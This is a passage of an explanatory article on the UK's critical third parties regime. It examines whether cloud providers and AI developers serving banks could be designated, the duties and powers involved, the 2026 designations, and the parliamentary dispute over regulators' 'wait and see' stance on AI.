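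The Treasury could also consider the model together with the provider's other services. Perhaps the banks could cope with losing the model alone, but not with losing both the model and their customer records.

It is less clear whether the developer could be a CTP, because its customer is the cloud provider. A CTP must be a company that provides services to financial firms, and the Act does not specify whether supplying them through another company counts. This would matter less if many banks also bought access directly from the developer, since those services might be enough to qualify it. A developer that only publishes a model for banks to download and run may not be providing them with a service.

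If the Treasury designated the cloud provider but not the model's developer, the regulators could treat access to the model as a "systemic third party service", meaning one whose disruption could threaten the financial system. The developer would then probably be a "Key Nth Party Provider", meaning a company in a designated provider's supply chain that is essential to such a service. The Bank of England's guidance for suppliers, *Operational resilience* (2024), defines both terms. The cloud provider would have to manage the risk of relying on the developer, but the regulators could not give the developer orders.

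The regulators would have slightly more reach if both companies belonged to the same group, because they can demand information from other companies in a critical third party's (CTP's) group, although they can give directions only to the CTP itself.

The Treasury is therefore more likely to designate the cloud provider than the developer, because the provider runs the model and gives banks access to it. The Treasury could also designate the developer if the developer sold important services directly to enough banks.

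### What a designated supplier must do

The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a company only after it is designated, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Some duties start later, after a transitional period.

The regulators set eight requirements for operational risk and resilience, ranging from governance and cyber security to how a company would end a service. Three that are closely relevant to AI require a CTP to manage risks in its supply chain, control changes to its systems, and map the resources each systemic service needs. In the fraud-checking example, the cloud provider would have to include the AI developer in that map and have a sound process for introducing a new version of the model.

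A CTP must also assess its own compliance and show the regulators the evidence. It must test its services against severe but plausible scenarios and rehearse its plan for handling a serious incident. It must share some of the results with the financial firms that use its services, which should give them more information than a vendor's general assurances.

When a serious incident happens, the company reports to the regulators in stages, from an initial report to a final one. This duty can apply even if the service stays online, because the regulators' definition of disruption includes a fall in quality and a service "not performing as intended". If an update made the fraud model block thousands of genuine payments, the cloud provider would probably have to report it. The duty offers less protection against a subtle error in loan assessments, because the company can't report a problem it hasn't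 noticed.

The rules cover only systemic services, except for a general duty to be open with the regulators. However, the regulators can ask a CTP about a service that could become systemic because firms are adopting it rapidly. They could, for example, ask a designated cloud company how many banks had started using its new AI agents, and for what, before any of those banks relied on the agents for payments.

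### Powers to investigate, direct and punish

Each regulator can direct a CTP to do or stop doing something. The regulator normally has to give notice and consider the company's response first, but it can make the direction take effect immediately if necessary. The company can challenge the decision before a tribunal.

If the purpose of an order is to reduce a threat to the financial system, the company is immune from claims for damages over what it does in good faith to comply. During an outage, for example, a regulator might order a cloud provider to restore banks' payment systems first. A retailer that had to wait longer as a result could not win damages from the provider for following the order.

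The regulators can also require a report from an outside expert and appoint investigators, who can apply for a warrant to enter premises.

If a CTP breaks the rules, a regulator can say so publicly. It can also ban the company from serving financial firms, ban firms from using it, or attach conditions to the service. Section 18 doesn't give regulators the power to fine a CTP for breaking the rules.

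A regulator can impose a ban only if it is satisfied that the ban will not threaten financial stability. This makes a full ban, the most severe penalty, very hard to use against the most important suppliers, because cutting banks off from their main cloud providers would cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent. A ban on new contracts would be easier to justify, and a public reprimand could still hurt a company whose customers are cautious banks.

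The regime does not require regulators to license or approve AI models before banks can use them. Designating a provider is not the same as authorising it, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), and oversight covers only the resilience of the services that financial firms receive. Those firms are still responsible for vetting their suppliers and having contingency plans.

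The regime also does not limit how many banks can depend on one company. It could make a dominant cloud provider more reliable without making the market less concentrated.

### The nine companies

The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They covered UK or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as the government announced in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026).

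On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to the firms designated as critical third parties (CTPs) (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is best known as an investment manager, but it also supplies other institutions with investment management software. Form3 runs its payments technology on several clouds at once, so one CTP may depend on others.

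Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their clouds, and the regulators could treat that access as a systemic service. The July announcement named the companies but not the services, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether AI models are covered.

The European Union acted earlier than the UK. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets requirements for both financial firms and the companies that supply them with important digital services, as A&O Shearman's *The UK's new regime for critical third party supervision* explains. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisory authorities designated 19 technology providers as critical, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft companies. The EU's overseers issue recommendations to these providers, whereas the UK regulators can give binding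 directions.

Several companies now have to satisfy both the UK and EU systems, often with the same data centres and staff. The UK and EU authorities have signed an agreement to share information and coordinate their oversight. Wraight reports that Constantin Cotzias, Bloomberg's European director, said "a coherent global approach will be key".

### The dispute over "wait and see"

The UK had not designated any providers when the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the Bank, held a hearing on AI on 15 October 2025. The four witnesses came from the Bank and the FCA and did not include Benjamin.

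Jonathan Hall of the FPC said threats to vital services such as payments often come from third-party providers, operational problems or cyber-attacks. He did not think the AI that firms had already adopted posed a systemic risk, so the FPC had made no recommendations about it. If such a risk emerged, he expected firms and their supervisors to respond first, and the FPC might then recommend further action.

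Tom Mutton, speaking for the Bank, stressed how little firms may know about the models they buy. He said one of the hardest tasks was knowing when a model had changed, and that certain critical uses would need further safeguards such as kill switches. He thought preventing every failure was unrealistic, and wanted firms to be able to limit the disruption and recover.

The FCA's witnesses saw less need for new rules. Jessica Rusu listed critical third parties and concentration among the risks of AI, but argued that detailed rules could quickly become outdated. David Geale said that AI could worsen firms' existing dependence on suppliers, but that regulators already had tools to deal with it. He pointed to the rules that make named senior managers accountable, and said a manager could not escape blame by claiming not to understand a product. When asked, he said he knew of no case in which the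 regulators had told a firm that its management was unable to handle the risks of AI.

This evidence did not reassure the MPs, who in a January 2026 report accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. Their chair, Dame Meg Hillier, said "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident, as quoted in mallowstreet's *Treasury moves to regulate cloud providers*.

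The MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and could not see why it had been so slow to use its powers. They asked the FPC to monitor progress and, if necessary, make a formal recommendation to the Treasury. They also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests.

Sarah Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She rejected the "wait and see" label and described several years of work on AI, including guidance, surveys and discussions with firms. The FPC had found that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that would create systemic risk, though it expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. It had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

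Breeden said that preparations on the CTP regime were advancing and that Treasury officials were gathering the evidence they needed. She confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. She did not commit the FPC to a formal recommendation, but said it would keep monitoring the regime and whether it reduced systemic risk.

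The Treasury announced its first four designations just over three months later. It called its approach targeted and proportionate, and in November it said it expected the total to remain small. The law sets no maximum, and the Treasury can add companies at any time.

The MPs' complaint about delay was most justified for cloud providers. The FPC had called for more oversight in 2021, firms' dependence was well documented, and the rules had been in force for 18 months before they applied to any company. The Treasury was responsible for much of the delay, because the Bank can only recommend designating a company.

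The case for designating AI developers was weaker because few firms used their models for vital services. The MPs seem to have softened their position. After the July announcement, they welcomed the designations and said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as AI use grew, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

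Waiting could still mean that oversight comes too late. The Treasury's process takes six months and some duties have a transitional period, so an AI developer might not meet all the rules until a year or more after the regulators decided it was critical. Breeden's warning about rapid growth makes it conceivable that banks would begin to rely on its model for payments within a few months.

### What the Bank can do without a designation

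The Bank influences undesignated suppliers mainly through their customers. The PRA can tell a bank to negotiate better contracts, test its fallback plans or delay a risky project, and the supplier may have to improve its service to keep the business. In 2023 the PRA issued principles on how banks should manage the risks of their models. These apply to any technology, but the PRA wrote them with AI in mind and planned to build on them in 2026.

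A large AI developer might not change its product for one bank, and a bank cannot make it reveal which other banks it serves. The regulators have started to collect more of this information themselves. According to the briefing *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*, the FCA published final rules in March 2026 on how firms must report operational incidents and important third-party arrangements, as part of a single system with the Bank and the PRA. By combining firms' reports, the regulators can find suppliers that many firms share and decide which to recommend for designation. They will still miss fourth parties that firms do not know about.

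The Bank can also run scenario tests. Breeden discussed the value of AI-related stress tests in a speech in October 2024, and by April 2026 the Bank was working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests of the financial sector. This falls short of the separate AI stress test that MPs wanted, but it may be more realistic, since a bank facing a cyber-attack might lose its AI tools at the same time as other systems.

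The Bank also co-chairs an industry group that has published two scenarios of attacks involving new AI technology, which firms can use in their own tests. The group has also set out how AI providers and financial firms should divide responsibility for security, which could prevent a bank and its supplier from each assuming that the other controls access to a model. But the CTP rules do not oblige an AI developer to take part in any test unless the Treasury has designated the developer as a CTP.

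The authorities could also ask for wider powers. Hall told MPs that the UK's policy of applying the same rules to every technology was not "hard-coded", and Breeden wrote that the Bank was still reviewing whether AI needed further guardrails. The Treasury can already designate an AI developer that provides critical services to financial firms. The authorities would need new legislation for powers beyond this, such as requiring approval before banks use a model, or overseeing a developer whose downloadable model many banks run on their own computers.
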